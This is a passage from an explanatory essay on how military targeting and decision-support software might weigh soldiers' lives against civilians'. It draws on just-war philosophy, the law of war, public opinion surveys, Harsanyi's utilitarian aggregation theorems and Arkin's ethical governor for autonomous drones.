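McMahan thinks Kasher and Yadlin's argument fails regardless of how much weight a state gives its soldiers' lives. Suppose a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if bystanders get hurt. Her instruction doesn't permit him to do anything that would be wrong for an orphan to do. Likewise, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot permit them to do more harm to foreigners than would otherwise be permissible.

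McMahan adds that Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine has an arbitrary result. It would let Israeli soldiers with a just cause put their own lives first, but never Palestinian fighters, however just their cause, because the Palestinians have no state with a duty to protect them. Kasher and Yadlin say that their reasons apply to anyone in a parallel situation, so their rule may pass a swap test in which two states change places, but McMahan's case shows that it fails when one party is not a state.

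On McMahan's account, people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, and wearing a uniform is not enough. Soldiers who defend their country against an invasion have normally done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, whereas the invaders have. McMahan considers it possible that some civilians who share responsibility for the war are also liable to certain harms, especially as side effects of attacks on military targets.

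On this view, equal weights can be wrong even for someone who favours no nation. If the army attacking the town is the aggressor, its soldiers' deaths may count for less than those of innocent residents, so *k* may be below one. If the army is fighting a just war, a resident who willingly lets fighters shoot from his roof may have a weaker claim than the child next door. McMahan would therefore not give one weight to all soldiers and another to all civilians. But he would not choose plan A, because he denies that soldiers in an unjust war may kill extra civilians for their own safety and also rejects the doctrine that soldiers in a just war may put themselves first.

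This complicates the swap test. Swapping the two armies' nationalities may also swap aggressor and defender, so a changed verdict would prove partiality only if the tester had held responsibility for the war fixed. However, McMahan's account would be hard to use in a targeting system, because nearly every government believes its cause is just, and a sensor cannot detect whether the man on the second floor invited the fighters in or was too frightened to refuse.

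### Rules chosen in ignorance

The American philosopher Richard Brandt approached the problem by asking who should choose the rules. In *Utilitarianism and the Rules of War* (1972), he imagined rational people who expect that their country may one day be at war, but who know nothing that would let them tailor the rules to their own advantage. He argued that they would choose the rules with the best long-term consequences for everyone. They would not accept a rule that stopped a country from using the force it needs to win, because they might live in that country. Within that limit they would permit a destructive action only if its contribution to victory was worth more than the harm. If *V* is the value of victory to all concerned, Δ*p* the increase in its probability and *H* the expected harm to both sides, the condition is

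Δ*p* × *V* > *H*.

Both plans would take the town, so Δ*p* × *V* is the same for each and only *H* differs. People who might turn out to be anyone in the town or the army have no reason to count soldiers more than civilians, so they would prefer plan B. The answer could change if plan A made victory more likely. An army could easily abuse the formula, because a commander who considers his own victory enormously valuable can justify almost any *H*. Brandt asked for the value of victory to all concerned, including the enemy, and a general is poorly placed to judge that during a war.

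Brandt was replying to Thomas Nagel, who had argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Nagel held that hostile treatment must be a response to something about the person who suffers it. A soldier can explain to an enemy gunner why he is shooting at him, but he could give no such explanation to families whose city he burns to frighten their government into surrender. Nagel called this position absolutism and described it as a limit on utilitarian reasoning, not a replacement for it.

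In the town, the limit does not rule out either plan, because the civilian deaths are side effects of both. Nagel's absolutist could then compare the numbers. But if the planners changed plan A so that it killed the six civilians on purpose, to make others flee, the absolutist would rule it out at any value of *k*. Applying this limit requires knowing whether each death is intended or a side effect, and a casualty forecast does not contain that information. Nagel admitted that absolutism has a drawback. He thought a person could face a catastrophe so great that every available choice was wrong.

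### What the law settles

The law of war is impartial between the two armies, binding aggressors and defenders by the same rules. McMahan and other critics doubt that soldiers on the two sides are morally equal, but most of these critics accept the legal rule for practical reasons. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British jurist, thought it impossible to imagine a war in which the rules bound only one side and benefited only the other.

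The law goes further for wounded soldiers and fixes the weight. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, like the later Article 10 of Protocol I, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An army that holds three of its own wounded and one wounded enemy must therefore use a *k* of exactly one.

Medics do not always follow this rule. Luban cites figures collected by the ethicist Michael Gross, who asked military medical staff whom they would treat first if they had only one treatment kit. American medical officers at Walter Reed hospital overwhelmingly chose the American, "because he's our brother". Ten of nineteen Israeli medics also chose their comrade, even if his injuries were less serious. Among American military physicians who served in the 1991 Gulf War, a third disagreed that medical need is the only criterion, and 22 per cent would treat wounded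 enemy prisoners only after all allied forces. Luban reads these results as evidence that medical impartiality is robust, since most of the Gulf War physicians supported it. The Israeli sample is too small to generalise from, but many of the Gulf War physicians would still break a rule that has hardly any exceptions.

No article of the treaty assigns a weight to force protection. Soldiers have to take "feasible" precautions for civilians, but the treaty does not specify how much danger makes a precaution unfeasible. Some delegations at the negotiations wanted "feasible" to take account of the success of military operations, which the ICRC's commentary rejected as too broad. *Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War*, from IBEI, a research institute in Barcelona, also notes that an army cannot logically minimise both its own losses and civilian losses when reducing one increases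 the other.

Luban nevertheless argues that the law implies a numerical limit. If an army's only gain from a tactic is to save a certain number of soldiers, he reasons, killing more civilians than that must be excessive. This would make plan A unlawful. He admits that the treaty does not say so explicitly. The Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court prosecutes war crimes, makes his reading harder to enforce because it covers only attacks whose civilian harm is "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage.

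Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, say that international law currently offers no clear answer. They think part of the trouble is that the disputants want one standard for every decision. A government deciding whether to answer border raids with a campaign, a general choosing between bombers and infantry, and a company trying to rescue a captured comrade all have to consider proportionality, but in different ways. In their rescue case, an elderly couple in the house will probably die in the crossfire. If the couple were certain to die in a rescue, and the captive certain to die without one, the company would need a *k* above 2 to go in. Bohrer and Osiel argue that the positions of Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban each fit one level of command better than the others. If they are right, an army should not install the same *k*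 at every headquarters.

### What the public would accept

A government might hope to settle how much weight to give its own soldiers' lives by asking its citizens. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by the American political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reports a July 2015 survey that the polling company YouGov gave to a representative sample of American adults. It described an imaginary war in which Iran has attacked an American ship and the United States has invaded. The president can continue the ground war, in which about 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred to use it. When it would kill two million, about 48 per cent preferred to use it, and about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president did.

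If they cared only about deaths, people who preferred the bomb in the first version were using a *k* above 5, and those who preferred it in the second were using a *k* above 100. This is a rough inference, because respondents may also have wanted to end the war sooner or punish Iran. The choice also differs from the one in the town because the bomb kills civilians deliberately to put pressure on their government, which Nagel's absolutist rules out.

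Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Most of their respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and support for the attack fell when people had first considered its legality or ethics. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), Janina Dill and Livia Schubiger varied several features of a possible war at once for 3,000 American respondents, and found that moral and legal considerations, as well as military ones, affected their support. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked about nuclear strikes and foreign civilians in Britain, France, Israel and the United States, and found considerable support for such strikes in all four countries.

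Another survey by Sagan and Valentino, from 2019, bears on McMahan's view. Most Americans judged soldiers partly by the justice of the war they fought in, and many would let a war crime against civilians go unpunished if the soldiers responsible had a just cause. Walzer warned that different questions might have produced different answers. Excusing such crimes distorts McMahan's position, because a just cause does not make innocent civilians liable to be harmed.

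Professional soldiers may be less partial than the public. Luban asked officers who taught ethics at West Point about "going in heavy" to protect troops, and quotes three majors who had fought in Iraq and a colonel. All four thought soldiers must accept some risk for civilians. One major was unsure whether a soldier had to value his own life less than a civilian's, but insisted that he "must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban concedes that career officers trained in philosophy are not a representative sample. Conscripts might answer differently. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books argues that death is an occupational risk for professionals but not for the civilians who make up most of Israel's army.

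Even a perfect opinion survey would be a dangerous source of weights. Governments need public support to keep fighting, and President Clinton probably could not have intervened in Kosovo in 1999 if he had needed ground troops. NATO pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and according to McMahan the loss of accuracy killed more civilians, including some of the Albanians NATO had come to protect. Luban objects that if an army could treat its public's fear of casualties as a military reason, the nation most afraid of casualties would have the widest permission to kill foreign civilians. A designer who took *k* from opinion surveys would write that permission into the software, and would have to raise *k* after every battle that made the public more afraid.

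## Can collective welfare be written as a formula?

A rule that counts a soldier's death *k* times as much as a civilian's still has to combine the two, and adding them is only one way. Economists call any formula that turns each person's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes a social welfare function. The American economist Abram Bergson, who introduced the idea, let people choose its form according to their own ethical values. The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi thought they had much less choice, arguing in a 1953 article and in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that anyone who accepts a few modest principles about risk must add up individual welfare.

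### Measuring welfare with gambles

Harsanyi measures utility by comparing gambles. Suppose a wounded soldier prefers full recovery to surviving with an amputated leg, and prefers either to death. On a scale where full recovery has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, amputation has a utility of 0.9 if she finds certain amputation exactly as good as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of death. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of amputation or death has a utility of 0.45.

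This works only if her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) lists four. Completeness means that she can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she ranks A with a small enough risk of C above B, and C with a small enough chance of A below B.

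*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that continuity implies no good is infinitely more valuable than another, which excludes some military doctrines. An army that would not accept even the smallest extra risk to one soldier for the sake of any number of foreign civilians violates continuity, so Harsanyi's results do not apply to it.

### The impartial observer

In his first argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has to rank plans without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone affected. He holds that her preferences are the moral ones. She is rational, meaning she obeys the four axioms. She is also sympathetic, meaning that when she imagines being a particular person, with that person's tastes, she ranks gambles as that person does.

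Suppose a plan affects only Ann and Bob. For the observer it is an even gamble between living with Ann's outcome and living with Bob's. Write *A* for Ann's utility and *B* for Bob's. Since the observer shares Ann's ranking of gambles whenever she imagines being Ann, her scale for Ann's life can differ from Ann's own only in its unit and its zero point. Her value for Ann's outcome is therefore *pA* + *c*, and for Bob's it is *qB* + *d*, where *p*, *q*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers. The plan as a whole is worth

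½(*pA* + *c*) + ½(*qB* + *d*).

The constants *c* and *d* are the same for every plan, so the observer can ignore them and rank plans by the weighted sum *pA* + *qB*. The same steps work for any number of people. But the argument provides no source for *p* and *q*, which express how much a change in Ann's life matters to the observer compared with a change in Bob's.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, which does not use the observer, has three premises as Greaves presents it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms. The second is that the overall ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are all things considered, also obeys them. The third, strong ex ante Pareto, connects the individual rankings to the overall one: if one gamble is at least as good as another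 for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that people judge the gamble before they know how it turns out. Together, the premises imply that the overall value of a plan is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

The proof for two people is short. Let *V* be the overall value, set at 0 if Ann and Bob both die and at 1 if both recover fully. Suppose a surgical plan would leave Ann without a leg and Bob without an eye. Compare two gambles:

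- an even chance that both survive with those injuries or that both die;
- an even chance that only Ann survives, without her leg, or that only Bob survives, without his eye.

Ann has a 50 per cent chance of living without a leg and a 50 per cent chance of dying in both gambles, and Bob's chances are likewise the same in both. By the Pareto premise, the gambles are equally good. By expected utility theory,

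½*V*(leg, eye) + ½ × 0 = ½*V*(leg, dead) + ½*V*(dead, eye),

and doubling both sides gives

*V*(leg, eye) = *V*(leg, dead) + *V*(dead, eye).

Bob is dead in *V*(leg, dead) whatever happens to Ann, so the overall ranking has to follow Ann's. *V*(leg, dead) therefore equals Ann's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the total is a weighted sum of their utilities.

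Addition comes from the premise that it doesn't matter whether deaths occur together or separately, as long as each person's chances are the same. A commander might disagree if Ann and Bob are the only two people who can operate a radio, and prefer the gamble in which one of them certainly survives. Harsanyi deliberately excluded such reasons because he wanted the overall ranking to depend on what is good for individuals, not on the separate interests of a state. A designer could still account for the radio's value by counting the people who would die without it.

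*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision-maker departs only slightly from the Pareto premise, the resulting formula is still close to a weighted sum.

### Where equal weights come from

The theorem permits partiality. An army that counts its own soldiers 2.5 times as much as civilians still uses a weighted sum with positive weights, so it satisfies every premise. The weighted form may exclude very little. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which offers a new proof, observes that if people's preferences over a list of plans are diverse enough, any overall ranking that obeys the axioms equals some weighted combination of those preferences. Some of the weights may be negative, which the strong Pareto premise forbids. Even so, a designer who says that his software maximises a weighted sum tells the public almost nothing unless he also publishes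 the weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding two assumptions. People must be able to compare one person's level of well-being with another's, and the overall ranking must satisfy anonymity. Let *f* be Ann's weighted utility and *g* Bob's. For any two levels *s* and *t*, anonymity requires

*f*(*s*) + *g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) + *g*(*s*),

so *f*(*s*) − *g*(*s*) = *f*(*t*) − *g*(*t*). The gap between the two scales is the same at every level and cancels out when anyone compares plans. Ann and Bob therefore have the same scale, and *k* is 1.

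The assumption about comparing people is necessary. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the units of each person's utility have meaning. If Bob's scale ran from 0 to 100 and Ann's from 0 to 1, "equal" weights would count Bob's life a hundred times as much as Ann's. A programmer can set everyone's scale at 0 for death and 1 for recovery, but this is a decision to treat their lives as mattering equally, which the programmer cannot derive from the gambles people would accept.

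*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies Harsanyi's theorem to the goals of machines, points out that the weights, whatever they are, must be the same in every state and under every policy. An army that followed Bohrer and Osiel's reasoning and used a different *k* at each level of command would have to give up one of the theorem's premises.

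### Utility and well-being

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not shown that he was adding up well-being. The soldier's 0.9 for amputation depends both on how bad losing a leg would be and on how much she dislikes risking her life. Weymark (2012) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991, and described Harsanyi's results as arguments for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

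Health economists sometimes measure well-being by asking how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time with an injury. Suppose the soldier thinks ten years with one leg would be as good as 8.1 healthy years. Her well-being after an amputation is then 0.81, although her utility is 0.9, the square root of 0.81. Suppose also that a field hospital with patients like her can prevent either one death or ten amputations. The death would mean a loss of 1 in utility, and the amputations would mean a loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the two choices are equally good by Harsanyi's sum. In well-being, the death would still mean a loss of 1, but the amputations would mean a loss of 10 × 0.19 = 1.9, so a classical utilitarian would prevent the amputations. Adding the square roots of well-being gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. This view is called prioritarianism, and Harsanyi's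 theorem does not rule it out.

Harsanyi's defenders can close the gap with Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives that person at least as much expected well-being. But then a gamble with equal chances of doubling a person's well-being and losing all of it is just as good for them as keeping what they have. The philosopher John Broome, who did much to make Harsanyi's work known, concedes that this looks implausible at first.

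Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have confused it with something else. Someone who says that one box is twice the size of another might mean its volume or the length of its sides, and nobody can call them wrong until they say which. Likewise, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to give "well-being" a precise meaning. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considered a related defence by Broome and Mathias Risse. He accepted that it drew on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but did not find it convincing as an ethical argument.

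Greaves may be right that much of the dispute is about words, but the field hospital still has to decide whom to treat. If everyone either dies or recovers fully, the two scales agree, because both give those outcomes 0 and 1. With equal weights, the sum is then the expected number of survivors. Software that counts only deaths can therefore avoid the dispute, but it ignores non-fatal injuries such as the loss of a leg.

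### Fair chances

In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond argued against the independence axiom. Suppose a rescue helicopter has one free seat, and Ann and Bob, who have identical wounds, will each die without it. Giving the seat to either of them scores 1 in the sum, and so does tossing a coin, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. This conflicts with the axioms, which imply that a random choice between two equally good options can't be better than either.

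Harsanyi doubted that randomising makes a decision any fairer. Other defenders of the sum include fairness in the description of the outcome. Bob may be worse off if he dies because a medic passed him over than if he dies after losing a toss, so the sum can favour the toss without breaking any axiom. But a designer who is free to redescribe outcomes can make almost any decision look consistent. Diamond's position also has a difficulty. If a toss is better than simply giving Ann the seat, that seems to imply tossing again after the coin lands in her favour. His supporters can answer that Bob has already had his chance, but then the right decision depends on the past as well as on the outcomes still possible.

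An army could use the sum and break exact ties at random, which would satisfy both men in the helicopter case. They would still disagree if Ann's chance of surviving the flight were 51 per cent and Bob's 50, because an army using the sum would then give Ann the seat every time.

### Three formulas that pass the swap test

Suppose three groups of 100 people are in danger, and planners must choose one of three evacuation plans. The table gives each group's chance of survival under each plan, and each plan's score under three formulas.

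| Plan | Chances of survival | Sum | Lowest chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | **2.10** | 0.30 | 0.243 |
| Y | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 1.95 | **0.65** | 0.275 |
| Z | 0.8, 0.8, 0.45 | 2.05 | 0.45 | **0.288** |

The sum is highest for X, which would save 210 people on average, against 205 for Z and 195 for Y. The worst-off rule, which economists associate with Rawls, ranks options only by the lowest chance any group has, and Y comes first. The product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is highest for Z. Moving from X to Z multiplies the third group's chance by 1.5 and each of the other two groups' chances by 8/9, so the product becomes about 1.19 times as large (1.5 × 8/9 × 8/9).

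All three formulas satisfy anonymity, because exchanging the groups leaves every score in the table unchanged. An officer therefore couldn't tell which formula the software used by swapping the groups' nationalities. Impartiality doesn't determine how much inequality to accept to save more people.

The three rules are special cases of one formula,

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where *u*ᵢ is the welfare, or here the chance of survival, of group *i*, and α measures aversion to inequality. With α at 0 this is the sum. At α = 1 the formula becomes a sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the worst-off rule. In the evacuation, X is best for any α below about 0.35, Z is best from there to about 1.42, and Y is best above that. A designer who picks α is making a moral choice as important as the choice of *k*.

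Harsanyi would say the planners must choose X, since the groups' utilities are just their chances of survival. Anyone who prefers Y or Z must reject one of his premises. If planners apply the worst-off rule or the product to people's chances, they side with Diamond and give up independence. Giving Ann the seat scores 0 under both rules because Bob's chance is 0, while the toss scores 0.5 under the worst-off rule and 0.25 under the product. If they apply either rule to final outcomes and then average the scores, they violate the Pareto premise. A gamble with an even chance that Ann and Bob both live or both die would score higher than one in which exactly one of them lives, even though each person has a 50 per cent chance of survival in either gamble.

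The British economist Marcus Fleming first developed Harsanyi's third argument, which does not use probabilities. Its premise is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, their ranking should not depend on how everybody else is doing. With some technical assumptions, this also leads to a sum. But the quantity in that sum need not be well-being. It could be the logarithm of well-being, in which case the sum ranks outcomes the same way as the product. The argument therefore excludes the worst-off rule but does not settle the choice between X and Z.

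### What people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which formula matches people's intuitions. They asked American adults, recruited online, to advise a local health department. Each participant chose the "best compromise" from three proposals affecting three equal groups. The proposals shortened waiting or travel times, cut the cost of a medical visit or added years of life. In one case, one proposal gave the groups benefits of 1, 101 and 101, and another gave 51 to each. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

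The main comparison used 18 cases in which the two formulas disagreed, and collected 216 answers in each of four conditions. When participants saw only numbers, 116 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would have given 72 for each. Support for the product was highest with a bar chart, even though the chart's total area represented the sum. In that condition, 165 answers matched the product and 26 matched the sum. With a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, 145 matched the product and 38 the sum. With both charts, 158 matched the product and 24 the sum.

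Participants without charts may not have followed the task well. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, they chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, compared with 85 to 100 in the conditions with charts. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product to the worst-off rule when the two disagreed. They cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to protecting the worst off.

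Using the product formula in a targeting system on this evidence would be a mistake. The phrase "best compromise" prompts people to look for something every group could accept, and nobody in the health scenarios was an enemy or had to die. The choice of formula may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues estimated that the sum and product formulas led to different choices in 0.7 per cent of cases from Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, but in 15 per cent of another collection of moral dilemmas.

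They also gave the task to language models of the time. GPT-4 chose the product over the sum when the two formulas disagreed. But in the main set of cases where the formulas agreed, it did no better than chance in three of the four conditions, so it may not have been following either one. The result is now historical, since developers have long since replaced GPT-4.

### Enemies with different beliefs

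Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what may happen. Enemies seldom do. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing, which is fatal, a utility of −5, and calling off the duel a utility of 0. A man who thinks he will win with probability *p* expects

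*p* − 5(1 − *p*),

which is above zero if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Suppose each gives himself a 90 per cent chance. Each then expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and prefers to fight. Both prefer the duel, so the Pareto premise says that it is better overall. Yet one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, for a total of −4 whoever wins.

The two men agree to the duel only because they disagree about who is likely to win. They cannot both be right, since the chances they give themselves add up to 180 per cent. Earlier work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and by Philippe Mongin, had shown that when beliefs differ, no formula of Harsanyi's kind can respect every unanimous preference unless it lets one person dictate. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not respect agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs. They restrict the Pareto premise to choices where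 everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. From this they prove that society's utility function is a weighted combination of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted combination of individual probabilities. If society gives the two men's beliefs equal weight, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected utility of −2. The total is −4, so society prefers to call off the duel.

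Two governments can both reject a ceasefire because each expects to win. A decision-support system that relies on one army's intelligence may contain only that army's estimate of its chances, and giving the enemy's lives equal weight would not correct an error in that estimate. A mediator could combine both sides' estimates, but an army can't observe what its enemy really believes, and the enemy may have reasons to misreport it.

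In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) give a way to recognise such cases. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so agreement should count only if some shared belief could make the choice attractive to each party. No shared belief supports the duel, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 to attract him and below 1/6 to attract the second man. Peace talks between governments with very different aims could still pass this test.

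Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises the restricted Pareto condition because it may force society to follow a preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information. Suppose two patrol leaders have each read a different worrying report, and both put the risk of an ambush at 20 per cent. Someone who had read both reports might put the risk at 60 per cent, but the condition would still require a planner to take the road that both leaders prefer.

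### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person. Someone may reasonably accept a painful operation now to be healthier later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. If planners choose plan X over plan Y, they reduce the third group's chance of survival from 65 to 30 per cent to give each of the other groups another 25 percentage points. On average, 35 more people die in the third group, which gets nothing in return, and 50 fewer die in the others.

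Harsanyi's impartial observer seems especially open to this complaint, since she treats other people's lives as prizes in a lottery. The aggregation theorem avoids the imaginary lottery and starts from what is good for each separate person. But it still allows gains for some people to outweigh losses for others, which Rawls rejected.

His complaint is weaker when the harms are equal in size, because the argument from Ana and Ben for rescuing five swimmers instead of one did not need addition. It is much stronger when many small benefits compete with one grave loss. Suppose sparing a soldier an hour's march is worth 0.0001 on a scale where a life is worth 1. Sparing 20,000 soldiers the march is then worth 2, so adding up the values would justify a shortcut that killed a farmer. Many people who would rescue the five swimmers would refuse to take that shortcut.

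The worst-off rule has the opposite problem. If planners could raise the third group's chance under plan X from 0.30 to 0.31, the rule would let them cut the other two groups from 0.90 to 0.31. On average, this would save one person in the third group and kill 118 in the others.

### Lives and military advantage

Planners choosing between shelling a town and sending soldiers from house to house can count deaths under both options. But proportionality requires them to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, and these have no common unit. Harsanyi's theorem cannot supply one, because a destroyed bridge is not part of anybody's welfare. Brandt's rule was meant to make the comparison possible by putting a value on victory. Staff could estimate the value of destroying a rocket launcher from the number of people its rockets would otherwise kill. But the value of destroying a bridge depends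 on what both armies do for the rest of the war, so nobody can estimate it reliably.

Many lawyers conclude that proportionality is a judgement and not a calculation. The ICRC's commentary on Protocol I gives commanders fairly broad discretion and relies on their common sense and good faith. These lawyers also worry that officers who get a precise figure for expected deaths will focus on whether the figure is acceptable and neglect the earlier duty to look for a safer plan.

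The lack of a common unit can also undermine the completeness axiom. Suppose a commander cannot say whether destroying a bridge is worth six expected civilian deaths. If the two were exactly balanced, reducing the deaths to five would make the strike clearly worthwhile. He will probably still be unsure at five, so they were not exactly balanced, and he has no single exchange rate for the software to discover. He may still be certain that one death would be acceptable and sixty excessive, and a formula can fit those judgements without adding a more precise one.

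### Constraints, ranges and past decisions

One reply to Rawls and the lawyers is to replace some weights with constraints. A program could discard every plan that deliberately kills civilians or leaves any group with too small a chance of survival, then use the sum to choose among the rest. In the evacuation, the program would reject X and choose Z if the minimum chance were 0.4, and would choose Y if it were 0.5. A rule that no amount of convenience can justify a death would protect the farmer from the 20,000 marching soldiers.

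Constraints are hard to apply under uncertainty. A rule that forbids any risk of killing a farmer would stop the army from driving anywhere, and a rule that forbids only risks above 1 per cent treats 0.9 and 1.1 per cent very differently. It may even be impossible to check whether an action meets a constraint. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a robot whose decision to release an engineer depends on whether her railway control program could ever send a train into a group of workers. They prove that no algorithm can answer that question correctly for every program. The case is artificial, but the proof rules out any guarantee that software will always recognise the better option.

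Another reply is to use a range of weights. In the choice between shelling the town and fighting from house to house, the recommendation changes when *k* reaches 2.5. If a government will accept any *k* between 1 and 2, the software can recommend fighting from house to house without anyone choosing an exact number. If the range is 1 to 3, the software should show the commander both plans and state that the choice depends on whether a soldier's life counts for more than 2.5 civilian lives.

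*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who each have a set of utility functions because they cannot settle on one. An earlier extension by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon let the planner use a much smaller set than the people had. The 2026 paper adds a condition under which, if everyone has the same set, the planner must have it too, so he cannot claim to be more certain than everyone he is planning for.

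An army can also check its past decisions for consistency. Suppose a commander accepts one more expected death among his soldiers to spare two civilians in one town, but accepts three more civilian deaths to save one soldier in another. The first decision implies that *k* is at most 2, and the second implies that it is at least 3. If he had decided the other way in both towns, the same number of soldiers would have died and one more civilian would have lived.

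Some checks don't need a common unit. If a headquarters refused to strike one launcher when the strike was expected to kill one civilian, and later struck an identical launcher when the strike was expected to kill four, somebody should explain the difference. Perhaps the second launcher was about to fire. If nobody can find a reason, at least one of the decisions was probably wrong, even though no one can say how many lives a launcher is worth. But a headquarters that consistently gave civilians too little weight would pass these checks.

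## How have designers put moral weights into military software?

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed an early program that applied moral constraints before it compared casualties. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes how the program checks a drone's proposed attacks and blocks any that would break the rules. Its name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The simulated drone fired without human approval, which made it an autonomous weapon, but staff could use the same checks to advise a commander. Other designers have since tried to obtain moral weights from simulations or medical experts, and the Pentagon has paid for tests of how ethically autonomous weapons behave.

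### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the software that controls the drone and the hardware that fires its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor checks it against a list of prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and a list of obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation applies. Obligations and some prohibitions change with each mission, but nobody can alter the prohibitions taken from the law of war without two-key permission.

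If the attack passes these checks, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It then compares the result with a limit that depends on the target's importance, rated on five levels of military necessity. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. If the best release point is over the limit, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if no weapon qualifies, it does not fire. Arkin and his co-authors made up these limits for the demonstration.

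In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site, a protection the soldiers would have lost once they left. In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill anyone in the taxi.

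The search can select a more harmful weapon than necessary, because the program minimises carnage for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. In the earlier rocket launcher example, a large bomb has four expected civilian deaths and a small one has one. If the limit allows four deaths and both bombs count as able to destroy the launcher, the governor chooses the large bomb and never evaluates the small one. This conflicts with the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm. A programmer could make the governor compare all the weapons before choosing. But the large bomb is also more likely to work, so the programmer would have to decide how many civilian lives an extra 20 percentage points in the chance of success are worth, which the constraints do not specify.

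Carnage also needs weights, because it combines structural damage with three kinds of casualties. The published algorithm includes no such weights, and in the tests the program compared release points by expected civilian casualties. The algorithm counts only the people the drone's own weapons would hurt. Soldiers or villagers who will die if the drone holds its fire can affect the result only by raising the target's level of military necessity. Staff who assign level 5 to a launcher aimed at their garrison and level 3 to one aimed at a village are favouring their own side, even if the rest of the program treats everyone equally.

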